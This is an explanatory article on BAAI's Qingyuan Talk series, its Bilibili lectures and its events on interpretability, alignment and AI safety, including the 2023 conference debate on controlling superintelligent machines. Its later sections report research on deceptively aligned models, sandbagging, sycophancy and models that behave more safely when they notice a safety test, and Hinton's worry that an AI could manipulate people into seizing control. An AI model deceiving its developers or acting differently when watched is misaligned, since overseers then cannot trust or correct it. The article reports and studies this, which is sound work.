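# Qingyuan Talk (青源Talk) and the BAAI Community's lecture recordings on Bilibili

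## What are Qingyuan Talk and the BAAI Community channel?

Qingyuan Talk (青源Talk) is an online series of research talks from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a government-backed non-profit research institute. BAAI also has an online community for AI researchers and students, the BAAI Community (智源社区). It posts recordings of talks and of its annual conference under the same name on Bilibili, a large Chinese video site.

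Some of BAAI's speakers have discussed AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of that work concerned with what a system pursues. In a Tufts University talk abstract, *Paradigms of AI alignment*, a DeepMind scientist described it as working out how to get advanced AI to do what people want and not knowingly act against their interests. Huang's *Interpretability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* defines interpretability as the extent to which people can explain a model's predictions in terms their audience understands. Researchers often look for such explanations by studying the model's internal workings.

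Interpretability can help with alignment, but many people study it for other reasons, such as getting doctors to trust a diagnosis, so a talk on interpretability isn't necessarily about safety. This distinction matters especially in China. A research analyst at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that promotes AI safety, raised it in a reply to jskatt in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Quoting a February 2022 talk, the analyst wrote that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability, and fewer on questions closer to alignment, such as how to specify a system's goals.

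### The institute behind the talks

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the city's mayor, Chen Jining, witnessed the founding, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). Huang, BAAI's first dean, was then head of the university's computer science department. The Beijing Municipal Government credits the launch to its own Science & Technology Commission and to Haidian, the district where the city's best-known universities are. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* describes the institute as a body that implements the Beijing Zhiyuan Action Plan, a municipal programme.

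BAAI's partners included universities and companies. *智源论坛(第2期)* (2019), its notice for an early event, lists Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences alongside Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Meituan-Dianping and Megvii. In a later interview, summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), Huang described the institute's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". He also wanted BAAI to be the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing.

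Much of BAAI's early effort went into supporting people who already had jobs elsewhere. The BAAI Scholars programme, whose launch was covered by the news site Huanqiu, supports chief scientists, project managers, established researchers and young scientists, and aimed to select 100 scholars in 2019. Zhu Jun, for example, was both a BAAI Scholar and a professor at Tsinghua. This arrangement gave the new institute a ready supply of speakers and hosts. It also makes BAAI's output hard to separate from its partners' output. The city government's figure of more than 1,470 papers in three years is for papers that BAAI "assisted in publishing".

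BAAI also has its own research staff. Lin Yonghua, the institute's vice-president and chief engineer, put the number of full-time researchers at nearly 200 in a Shanghai lecture reported by 李 (2023) in *大模型引领AI新十年,如何潮涨不落*. Lin compared a finished chatbot to the tip of an iceberg and said BAAI's mission was to build the rest: base models, datasets, evaluation tools, and software that runs on different makers' chips, all released as open source for commercial use. The institute's best-known project is Wudao, a family of large language models, one of which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Jiang (2024) noted in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* that several Wudao researchers went on to lead prominent AI start-ups.

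One reason well-known foreign researchers accept the institute's invitations is that it recruited some of them early as advisers. Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, one of the most cited figures in machine learning, sat on its academic advisory committee and chaired a forum for young scientists at the BAAI Conference in June 2020. BAAI's *机器学习前沿* (2020), the notice for that forum, introduces five speakers, all at American universities. All five had studied as undergraduates at Peking University or Tsinghua, so the institute could reach Princeton, Stanford and Duke partly through former students of its founding partners.

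The conference itself is the other attraction. For the 2020 meeting, BAAI advertised six winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, more than a hundred other experts and 19 themed forums. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* records its nickname, the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the variety show that much of China watches at the lunar new year. The eighth conference opened on 12 June 2026. Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026) claims more than 10,000 people on site and over 5 million online viewers, and counts 14 Turing laureates among the speakers to date. The audience figures come from the organiser's publicity, and a "viewer" may be someone who watched for only a minute. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department had put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named there, alleging that it developed technology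 for military purposes.

BAAI's leaders had a personal interest in the safety of advanced AI well before the subject became common in China. The Concordia analyst who answered jskatt pointed to a 2021 article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. The article summarised approaches to alignment from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and acknowledged that the subject had received little attention in China. Huang and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, also endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on alignment. This history makes BAAI a less surprising host for safety lectures than if it were known only for its open-source models, though it doesn't prove that its leaders chose the speakers for a particular talk series.

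### Qingyuan Talk and its neighbours

The name 青源 combines 青, "green" or "young", with 源, "source", which also appears in BAAI's Chinese name. BAAI uses it for at least three things: the Qingyuan network (青源会) for young researchers, the online talk series Qingyuan Talk, and Qingyuan Forum (青源Forum), a separate series of research reports. The shared name suggests that the Talk serves the network's members or grew out of the network, but this is unconfirmed.

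Most of the practical details of Qingyuan Talk are also unconfirmed: the date of the first talk, the number of episodes, who may attend, the usual language and length, how speakers take questions, and whether the series still runs in 2026. The nearest guide is BAAI's notices for its other events between 2019 and 2021. They give a fair idea of how the institute runs events, but any one detail may not apply to Qingyuan Talk.

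The earliest of these events, the second BAAI Forum (智源论坛) in May 2019, was entirely in person. Over three mornings, fifteen scholars who all worked in Beijing gave half-hour talks at a conference centre in Zhongguancun, the city's technology quarter. Admission was free, and people registered in advance.

The subject was the mathematical foundations of AI, one of BAAI's main research directions, and interpretability was among its four stated problems. Dong Bin of Peking University complained in his abstract that most deep networks lacked transparency, which limited their use in science and medicine. His remedy was to read a network as a differential equation. In one common design, each layer adds a correction to whatever it receives, so that

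x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = xₙ + f(xₙ).

The simplest way to solve the equation dx/dt = f(x) on a computer has nearly the same form,

x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = xₙ + h·f(xₙ),

where h is the length of a time step. Passing data through the layers then resembles following a system through time, and a mathematician can use the theory of such equations to explain the network or to design a better one. Zhang Pingwen, also of Peking University, made a more general distinction. "Strong" mechanisms, such as quantum mechanics, are accurate and easy to interpret, but a model built on them may be impossible to compute. "Weak" mechanisms hold in a narrower range and explain only part of what happens. Zhang proposed using machine learning to find weak mechanisms in data, so as to get models that people can both compute and interpret. This is interpretability as a problem of applied mathematics. Neither man raised the control of AI systems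 in his abstract.

By the 2020 conference, BAAI was addressing a wider public. Three days before the conference began, it advertised Jordan's forum on CSDN, a Chinese blogging site for programmers. The notice included each speaker's biography and an abstract in English, on topics such as data privacy and programs that learn by playing against themselves. Readers could register through the notice, and registration was free for the first time.

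The most closely related event on record is a session of the Qingyuan Forum on 31 March 2021, which was not itself a Qingyuan Talk. BAAI's *青源Forum* (2021), again on CSDN, announced three speakers from 14:00 to 17:00 on Tencent Meeting, a video-conferencing service, or about an hour each including any questions. BAAI included the meeting number in the notice, so presumably anyone who read it could join, but did not mention a recording. The scholars in charge of the forum planned to invite leading researchers from around the world at irregular intervals, to spread new work quickly within China and bring different disciplines together.

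The three talks were highly technical:

- Ji Chunlin, of the Kuang-Chi Institute of Advanced Technology in Shenzhen, spoke on metamaterials, engineered materials whose response to different frequencies forms a curve with many peaks. Standard curve-fitting handles such peaks badly. Ji split each curve into terms with a physical meaning, and also tried to predict a material's fine structure directly from the curve with a neural network.
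- Liao Qifeng of ShanghaiTech University dealt with uncertainty in large engineering systems. His method analyses each component separately in advance and then combines the results by weighted sampling. His new work improved the step in which the components are joined.
- Ling Shuyang of NYU Shanghai took up a problem called orthogonal group synchronization. Suppose that many pictures show one object from unknown angles, and that a researcher can measure, with some error, only how each picture is rotated relative to another. The task is to recover every angle. Finding the best fit is in general computationally intractable, so Ling compared three kinds of shortcut and asked when each gives the right answer.

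Two of the three abstracts were in English and one was in Chinese, so it is unclear which language the speakers used. BAAI also numbered the session inconsistently, heading the notice "no. 3" but calling the same session the first further down. Issue numbers are therefore an unreliable way to work out the length of a BAAI series.

### The channel on Bilibili

Bilibili began as a site for animation fans and is still best known for viewer comments that scroll across videos as they play. It has also become a place to study. In 文汇报's *高质量内容的沃土,需要长期主义坚持* (2023), the company's chief executive, Chen Rui, said that seven members of China's national academies, three Nobel laureates and 645 noted teachers and scholars had accounts. Users were uploading 266,000 "knowledge" videos a day, about three times as many as a year earlier, and Chen said that the number of AI videos had grown faster than that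 of any other kind that year. Chen had good reason to stress this side of the site, and "knowledge" is the company's own category. Still, Bilibili was a sensible place for an institute to post lectures it wanted Chinese students to find.

Such a channel suited BAAI's original plans. About a year after the institute was founded, Huanqiu reported Huang Tiejun's account of its progress, which included building a community where researchers could exchange ideas, along with funding scholars. Recordings make those exchanges available to people who missed a session or never heard of it.

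Another series, FAI-Seminar, which is not BAAI's, gives an idea of how a research talk looks on the site. *双层优化问题最优一阶算法*, a talk by a Tsinghua doctoral student, 陈, runs just under an hour and covers a problem in optimisation. The organisers put the abstract and a short biography below the video, and a playlist of 47 recordings beside it, most of them between 55 minutes and an hour and a half. The playlist showed 197,000 plays, or roughly 4,200 a talk if that figure covers the whole list. By comparison, a hobbyist's video about building a self-driving bicycle, which Chen held up as a model of good content, had 4.83 million. A few thousand plays may still be many times the number of people who could have attended a specialist seminar.

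Unlike FAI-Seminar's playlist, BAAI's channel carries recordings from more than one kind of event, including the annual conference. A lecture posted under the BAAI Community name is therefore not necessarily a Qingyuan Talk, which affects any count of the channel's safety talks.

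## Which talks dealt with alignment, interpretability and AI safety?

No Qingyuan Talk on alignment, interpretability or AI safety is confirmed, but BAAI may well have held some, since there is no known list of episodes. The known events on these subjects were part of BAAI's other series, its annual conference, or a 2024 safety dialogue in which it was a partner. The table also lists three events held elsewhere that are easy to mistake for BAAI's, because a viewer might expect BAAI to host their speakers or cover their subjects.

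| Date | Speaker and subject | Event | BAAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Zhang Quanshi on interpretable image models | VALSE webinar | None known |
| May 2019 | Dong Bin on neural networks and differential equations | BAAI Forum no. 2 | Organiser |
| May 2019 | Zhang Pingwen on models people can compute and interpret | BAAI Forum no. 2 | Organiser |
| June 2023 | Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others on AI risk | BAAI Conference | Organiser |
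| March 2024 | Scientists' dialogue on "red lines" for AI | International Dialogue on AI Safety, Beijing | Partner |
| November 2024 | Yang Yaodong on aligning language models | Seminar at HKUST, Hong Kong | None known |
| June 2026 | Whitfield Diffie on AI and security | BAAI Conference | Organiser |
| July 2026 | Yoshua Bengio and others on frontier AI safety | World AI Conference, Shanghai | None known |

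Leaving aside the 2023 conference, the evidence for BAAI's events is announcements and news reports. No Bilibili recording of any of them is confirmed.

### Online talks

Searching for safety talks by keyword is unreliable. For example, BAAI's notice for the Qingyuan Forum of March 2021 includes an abstract by Ling Shuyang that mentions "joint alignment" as a use of group synchronization. This means lining up measurements of one object and is unrelated to an AI system's aims. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a talk on AI 安全 may be about hacking.

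Concordia AI ran a lecture series on AI alignment with Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian Christian and Jacob Steinhardt. One of its analysts called the series the first of its kind in China, but nothing connects it to BAAI. Another candidate is a public conversation between BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and Stuart Russell about Russell's book and the safety of artificial general intelligence. The same analyst said it took place at "one of China's most prestigious AI conferences" but didn't name the conference, which may have been BAAI's own.

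### Interpretability

Dong Bin's May 2019 talk, "Bridging Deep Neural Networks and Differential Equations for Image Analysis and Beyond", is the clearest example of a BAAI lecture on interpretability. In it, Dong treated a deep network as a differential equation.

One way to take the comparison further is to borrow a better solver. The simplest one, which matches the common network design, works out the next state from the current one alone. A two-step solver also uses the state before that. The matching network has the rule

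xₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)·xₙ + k·xₙ₋₁ + f(xₙ),

where k is a number that the network learns in training. If k is zero, the rule reduces to the common design. Otherwise each layer receives a mixture of the two layers before it. A designer can then use the theory of solvers to ask whether a small error in the input will grow or die away as it passes through the layers.

This is a fairly weak kind of interpretability. It helps explain why a design works, but a doctor would still not know why the network classified a particular scan as abnormal.

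To answer the doctor's question, a researcher has to look at what the trained network has learned. Zhang Quanshi of Shanghai Jiao Tong University did so in *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures* (Zhang, 2019), a talk for VALSE, a Chinese seminar on computer vision. The talk drew on several papers written with Song-Chun Zhu and others. The first concerned filters, the small pattern detectors from which image networks are built. In an ordinary network, one filter may respond to both a cat's head and its leg, so nobody can say what the filter stands for. Zhang's group added a term to the training objective that penalises such mixtures and pushes each filter to respond to a single part of one kind of object, without anyone having to label the parts beforehand. A person can then tell from the active filters roughly which parts of the animal led the network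 to its answer.

In a second paper, the group extracted an "explanatory graph" from trained networks. The graph's points stand for patterns inside the network, and its links show which patterns tend to occur together and in what arrangement.

Both methods depend on objects having visible parts, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a model that writes text. Concordia AI surveyed Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in an undated slide deck and found that work on interpreting the most advanced general-purpose models "appears more limited than other directions", while robustness research remained strong. If the survey is right, BAAI would have had fewer local speakers to choose from for a talk on interpreting large models, though it could also invite foreign ones.

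### The conferences since 2023

The 2023 conference focused particularly on AI risks and ethics, according to China Policy. No session devoted to AI safety is confirmed for the three conferences since. This is weak evidence of a change, because the conference has many parallel forums and news reports tend to focus on the opening and new models.

More than 200 scholars and industry leaders took part in the 2024 meeting, which ended on 15 June. The headline of Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) lists the meeting's main subjects as large models for language, multimodal data, robots and biology, along with a new version of FlagOpen, BAAI's open-source software.

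Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening of the 2025 conference on 6 June. According to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025), he described AI as a driver of industrial change and Beijing as the Chinese city with the most resources for it. A mayor could be expected to say this at any technology event, and it is little evidence of what the researchers discussed in the smaller sessions.

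At least one keynote in 2026 was relevant. Whitfield Diffie, who shared the 2015 Turing Award with Martin Hellman for founding work in modern cryptography, spoke about AI and security at the opening ceremony on 12 June. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (闫, 2026) reports his view that cryptography is the most rigorously developed part of information security, and that AI could improve how people test and validate cryptographic systems.

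That talk is about using AI to secure other systems, not about keeping AI itself under control. Diffie came closer to the question of control by predicting that by 2050 or earlier, machines will do everything and people will be unable to manage without them. Such dependence would make it hard to switch the machines off, but there is no report that Diffie drew this conclusion.

The best documented Chinese safety forum of 2026 was Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, held in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai rather than at a BAAI event. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, and the subjects included open-weight models and self-improving AI systems. President Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time that year, so an organiser who wanted officials to hear about safety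 would have had good reason to choose Shanghai.

### The Beijing dialogue of March 2024

BAAI's most substantial recorded involvement in AI safety after 2023 was outside its talk series, as the partner for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the attendees.

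The participants called for limits that no AI system should cross, whoever builds it. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take steps to gain undue power. It should not substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. To protect these limits, a system should also not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross them.

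BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, signed the statement, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and also signed the one from the next dialogue, in Venice. His signatures are better evidence of the leadership's views than inviting a speaker would be, since an institute can host a lecture without agreeing with it. They don't show that BAAI has applied the limits to its own models.

### Yang Yaodong's work on alignment

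Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University, also signed both statements. No BAAI talk by Yang is confirmed, but his work is still the best guide to what a Chinese alignment researcher in BAAI's small circle would present. He was a senior author on a long survey of the field, as were Gao Wen, who had written about the risks of artificial general intelligence with BAAI's Huang Tiejun two years earlier, and Song-Chun Zhu, the co-author of Zhang Quanshi's interpretability papers. Concordia AI staff members Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng also contributed to the survey.

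*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) sets out four aims for the field: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, meaning adherence to human moral norms. It also divides the work into "forward" alignment, which is training a system to have the right aims, and "backward" alignment, which is checking whether the training succeeded and governing the system accordingly. Interpretability research is part of alignment under this scheme, so a BAAI host who used it could reasonably advertise a talk like Zhang's as one on alignment.

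A year later Yang was questioning the main method of forward alignment. The abstract for a seminar on 22 November 2024, HKUST's *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models* (2024), concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. If it gives two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

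P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

average r − β·D,

where D measures how far its answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Yang asked whether RLHF training reliably converges, or settles down. One reason it might not is that the reward model's scores are based on people's comparisons of earlier answers. As the language model changes, the reward model has to score text unlike anything people compared, and the language model may produce answers that score well without being good. Yang also asked whether alignment by itself makes a model safer. It might not if alignment just means doing what the user wants, because some users want to do harm.

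The most basic of Yang's questions was whether language models can truly be aligned. Later research on "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, suggests that training can remove less than it seems to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes two papers on this from 2025. A team from several Chinese institutions identified the neurons tied to useful knowledge and kept them fixed while training the model to become worse at producing harmful answers. It reported a three- to fourfold gain in safety, with a loss of about 0.15% in general usefulness. Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon, however, found that many unlearning methods only suppress what the model knows, and that a little retraining brings it back. Developers therefore also need to know whether safety gains survive further training, since anyone can retrain a model whose weights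 are public.

Yang's 2025 paper with Guo Yike and others, *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, addresses the problem behind the last of the Beijing red lines. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its trainers wish while pursuing a different goal. Ordinary RLHF may miss this because it rewards the final answer, which can be good even when the model is deceptive.

The group's method is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The model assesses its reasoning for signs of deception as it goes, and the assessment becomes part of the reward. A model can therefore lose reward for a dishonest plan even when its answer looks harmless. The group built a benchmark of five kinds of deception, including sycophancy, pretending to accept the trainers' aims, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Concordia AI reports that the method cut deceptive behaviour by 43.8%.

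When a model grades its own reasoning, training could teach it to reason honestly or merely to write assessments that find nothing wrong, and both would earn the reward. The benchmark measures behaviour, so it should catch some cases where the model has only learned to write favourable assessments, but only if the model acts the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. *Evaluation Faking* (2025), by a Fudan University group led by Yang Min, examined that assumption. The group put models in situations that hinted, more or less openly, at a safety test, and read the models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed. Some models did notice and behaved more safely as a result, and the more capable ones were more prone to this.

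## What did the speakers at the 2023 BAAI Conference argue about AI risk?

The speakers disagreed mainly about whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Geoffrey Hinton saw no clear way to keep control. Yann LeCun expected engineers to do it by building a different kind of system, and Max Tegmark thought it possible if people ran only systems that came with a proof of safety. Stuart Russell objected to machines that pursue a fixed objective, while Sam Altman and Andrew Yao spoke largely about governance.

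The conference took place in Zhongguancun on 9 and 10 June 2023, though China Policy gives the dates as 9–11 June. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, and Yu Yingjie, a deputy mayor of Beijing, spoke at the opening. Wu spoke about closer cooperation between people and machines, including links between brains and computers, according to a news report translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

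The forum on AI safety and alignment took up the whole second day. LeCun and Tegmark spoke the day before, on the main programme.

| Speaker | Day | Took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 9 June | By video | Machines that learn, reason and plan |
| Max Tegmark | 9 June | In person | Keeping AI under control |
| Sam Altman | 10 June, safety forum | By video | International cooperation and alignment research |
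| Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao | 10 June, safety forum | Unconfirmed | Dialogue on AI safety and alignment |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 June, safety forum | Unconfirmed | Two paths to intelligence |

Longport's preview, *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), lists more speakers for the forum: Zhang Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI's chairman Zhang Hongjiang, Concordia AI's founder, the Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah, and Brian Christian, whose book on alignment was coming out in Chinese. News reports confirm only that Altman, Russell, Yao and Hinton spoke at the forum. BAAI hosted the conference, but it's unclear whether another organisation helped organise the forum.

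Huasheng News planned to stream the forum on its app, Weibo and WeChat, but the fullest record is of the talks LeCun and Tegmark gave the day before. The technology site PingWest (2023) published live captions of those talks and the questions that followed in *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法*. The captions include misheard words and a few gaps where the video froze. The evidence for the forum itself is news reports, which give the conclusions more fully than the reasoning.

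### Hinton on digital intelligence

Hinton, who had recently left Google, closed the forum with a talk called "Two Paths to Intelligence". He had given a lecture with the same title in Cambridge two weeks earlier, and its abstract, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), contrasts the two paths. On the digital path, software is separate from hardware, so any suitable computer can run the same program exactly, but this requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. On the analog path, a computer learns to exploit the quirks of its particular hardware. It needs far less power, but nobody can simply copy what it has learned to another machine.

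Hinton called the analog approach "mortal computation" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. He had been working on it to cut the energy large language models need. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he also presented a learning method for such machines, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which had worked well on two small image collections.

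Hinton argued that digital networks can share knowledge much faster than people can. A thousand copies of one network can each study different material and then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their connections, while people have to teach each other through words and examples. He concluded that artificial networks might soon surpass human intelligence, and that this could happen much faster than he used to think.

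Learning faster than people doesn't in itself give a machine a reason to take control from them, but Hinton worried that a machine extremely good at deception could get people to do whatever it needed, without having to act in the physical world itself. His example was an attack on a building in Washington by people who had been led to think they were saving democracy. He also knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

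Hinton partly supplied the best reply to that last point. Animals evolved to compete, whereas people build AI systems and may be able to leave out the aggressive goals. He thought this was a fairly small advantage. In 2025 he offered a more definite answer, that builders should give machines something like a mother's instincts towards people. TMTPost put this answer in its headline, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

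The concern about deception has become less speculative. In July 2025, Hinton, Yao and Russell signed a statement in Shanghai that cited evidence of AI systems deceiving their developers, Huanqiu reported.

### LeCun's machine that plans

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had no more confidence in language models than Hinton did. He considered them "inherently uncontrollable", but also not very intelligent. Such a model writes by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, then adding it to the text and predicting another. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

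P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 500 tokens has less than 1%. LeCun thought developers could reduce the error rate, but that the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length. He predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use these models.

The formula is right, but its assumptions are too strong. A model that checks its work can correct a mistake, and many different sequences of words can express a correct answer. LeCun's claim that language models can't really reason or plan is also out of date. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote the proofs in ordinary language. LeCun's five-year forecast runs until June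 2028, but it looks poor.

The same morning, Tegmark had challenged one part of LeCun's argument, that systems trained only on text have no knowledge of the underlying reality. He described a language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without being told the rules or even that there was a board. Researchers examined the model's internals and found a representation of the 8-by-8 board and its pieces. Othello is much simpler than the real world, but the example shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of whatever generated it.

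LeCun's own proposal was to give a machine an explicit model of the world and have it plan. The machine first estimates the current state of its surroundings, s₀. For each action a that it might take, its world model f predicts the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

A cost function, C, scores the predicted states. Before acting, the machine searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost,

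C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T).

Engineers already use a similar method, model predictive control. LeCun wanted machines to learn the world model and to plan at several levels of detail. A high-level plan for a trip from New York to Beijing might be to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from a chair. He said that nobody yet knew how to make machines learn this kind of planning, and that nobody had built the complete system.

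A network trained to predict the next frames of a video tends to average the possible futures and produce a blur. LeCun's world model would instead use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts both the present and the future into abstract descriptions and predicts the future description from the present one. This lets it ignore details that nobody could predict. But the network could get a perfect score by giving every scene the same description, so the training also has to force the descriptions to vary and carry information.

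LeCun's argument that his proposed machine could be controlled depends on its cost function. Its designers would fix the part containing the safety rules, and the machine couldn't change it. Other parts would represent the task and could be learned. A language model's training makes some answers more likely than others, but LeCun's machine would check each plan against its safety costs before acting. He said designers could therefore guarantee that its output met its safety objectives, and that such machines wouldn't want to take over the world.

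That guarantee is limited because the machine scores predicted states, so an error in its world model can let a harmful plan through. The costs also have to represent what people care about. Zhu Jun, who hosted the questions, raised the possibility that the cost module wouldn't work as specified. LeCun answered that designing it would take careful engineering but should be fairly straightforward, and that people could train some of the costs by rating the machine's outputs. He compared these trained costs to the reward models used in RLHF. His machine could exploit errors in them, just as a language model can exploit errors in a reward model.

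His stronger reply was about timing. He said that asking in 2023 whether superintelligent machines could be safe was like asking an aeronautical engineer in 1930 about the safety of turbojets, which nobody had invented yet. Once engineers had a design, he argued, they could spend years making it reliable, and one mistake in the objectives wouldn't let the machine escape. Anyone who shares Hinton's worry will find this last claim the hardest to accept, because a machine that is good at deception might hide its faults from inspectors in a way that an engine can't.

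### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Russell also compared language models with aircraft. According to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), he said that engineers can show how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but that nobody could similarly relate a language model's inner workings to its behaviour. He and LeCun therefore agreed that existing models weren't a sound basis for safe superintelligence, though they differed over what should replace them.

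Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model". *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023), his slides for a talk the month before, defines it as the view that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to serve its goals. LeCun's planner fits this definition closely. The problem with this approach is that if the designers leave something out of the objective, a more capable machine will pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

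Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want. He had argued for it in a lecture at Yao's institute, and the lecture's abstract appears in Tsinghua University's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (King, 2020) covers a lecture in which Russell had discussed how a machine could serve objectives it didn't know. It's unconfirmed whether he repeated the argument in his dialogue with Yao, and there is no evidence that Yao endorsed it there.

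An invented example shows why uncertainty could make a machine accept human control. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

Now suppose it first lets the person veto the action. The person knows the true value, allows the action if it's good and blocks it if it's bad. Blocking it is worth 0, so the expected value becomes

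0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The machine does better by asking, even though it has no separate rule telling it to obey. But this result depends on several assumptions:

- The machine's aim is the person's actual benefit, and its probabilities are about right.
- The person knows whether the action is good and decides accordingly.
- Asking costs less than 3, including any harm from the delay.
- The machine can't gain by misleading or pressuring the person.

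People often make mistakes, so the second assumption deserves a closer look. Let p be the chance that the action is good, and let q be the chance that the person makes the wrong decision, whichever kind of action it is. The value of asking is then 10p − 10q, and the value of acting at once is 20p − 10. Asking is better only when

q < 1 − p.

The machine should defer to a person only if the person would be wrong less often than the machine would be if it went ahead. With p at 70%, it should defer to a person who errs up to 30% of the time. With p at 99%, that limit falls to 1%. Uncertainty therefore protects people less as the machine becomes more confident, and not at all if the machine is confidently wrong about what they want.

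LeCun could reply that his fixed safety costs don't have this problem because they apply however confident the machine is, and that engineers would test and revise them before deployment. Russell's best answer is that the machine would have to permit any later revision, and a machine that is certain of its costs has no reason to value a correction. The two proposals are compatible, though. A planner like LeCun's could score each plan with several possible cost functions and check with a person when the scores conflicted. The designers would still have to decide which cost functions to include.

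### Tegmark's case for proof

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said he would never trust something much more intelligent than people unless he could prove it safe, so he wanted more than a machine with good reasons to defer. His method was mechanistic interpretability, the study of exactly how a trained network produces its results. Its least ambitious aim is to tell how far to trust a system, as a driver needs to know whether the brakes work. A more ambitious aim is to make the system more trustworthy. Tegmark hoped eventually to extract what a network had learned and rebuild it as a program whose behaviour people could prove.

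One of his examples was a small network that his group trained to add numbers "modulo 59", which means starting again from 0 after 58, much as a clock starts again after 12. At first the network's internal representations of the numbers had no useful order. Later in training they formed a circle. If the number a is at the angle

θ(a) = 2πa / 59,

then adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn brings the sum back to the start. Once the network had found this arrangement, it could answer sums it hadn't seen. A researcher who sees the circle knows why.

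Most networks are much messier, so Tegmark's group also trained them to simplify themselves. It gave each artificial neuron a position in space and added a penalty for long connections:

total loss = prediction error + λ · Σ |w|·d.

Here w is the strength of a connection, d is its length, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The network could reduce the penalty by dropping connections and keeping closely related neurons together. In one test, a tangled network separated into two independent parts, one for each quantity it had to calculate.

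Tegmark acknowledged that these were small examples. He proposed scaling up by having machines do most of the work. A superintelligent system could write a very long proof of its own safety, and people could check it with a short program that they fully understood, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The computer would run only software that had a valid proof.

But the proof needs an exact statement of what "safe" means. A program can provably follow a rule that leaves out something important, which is the same problem Russell described. Joseph Sifakis, another Turing Award winner at the conference, asked how anyone could validate the properties of systems that are hard to explain. He calls a system explainable only if its behaviour fits a mathematical model that people can understand. Tegmark's research might supply such models, but a proof about a system that acts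 in the world would also have to cover its surroundings.

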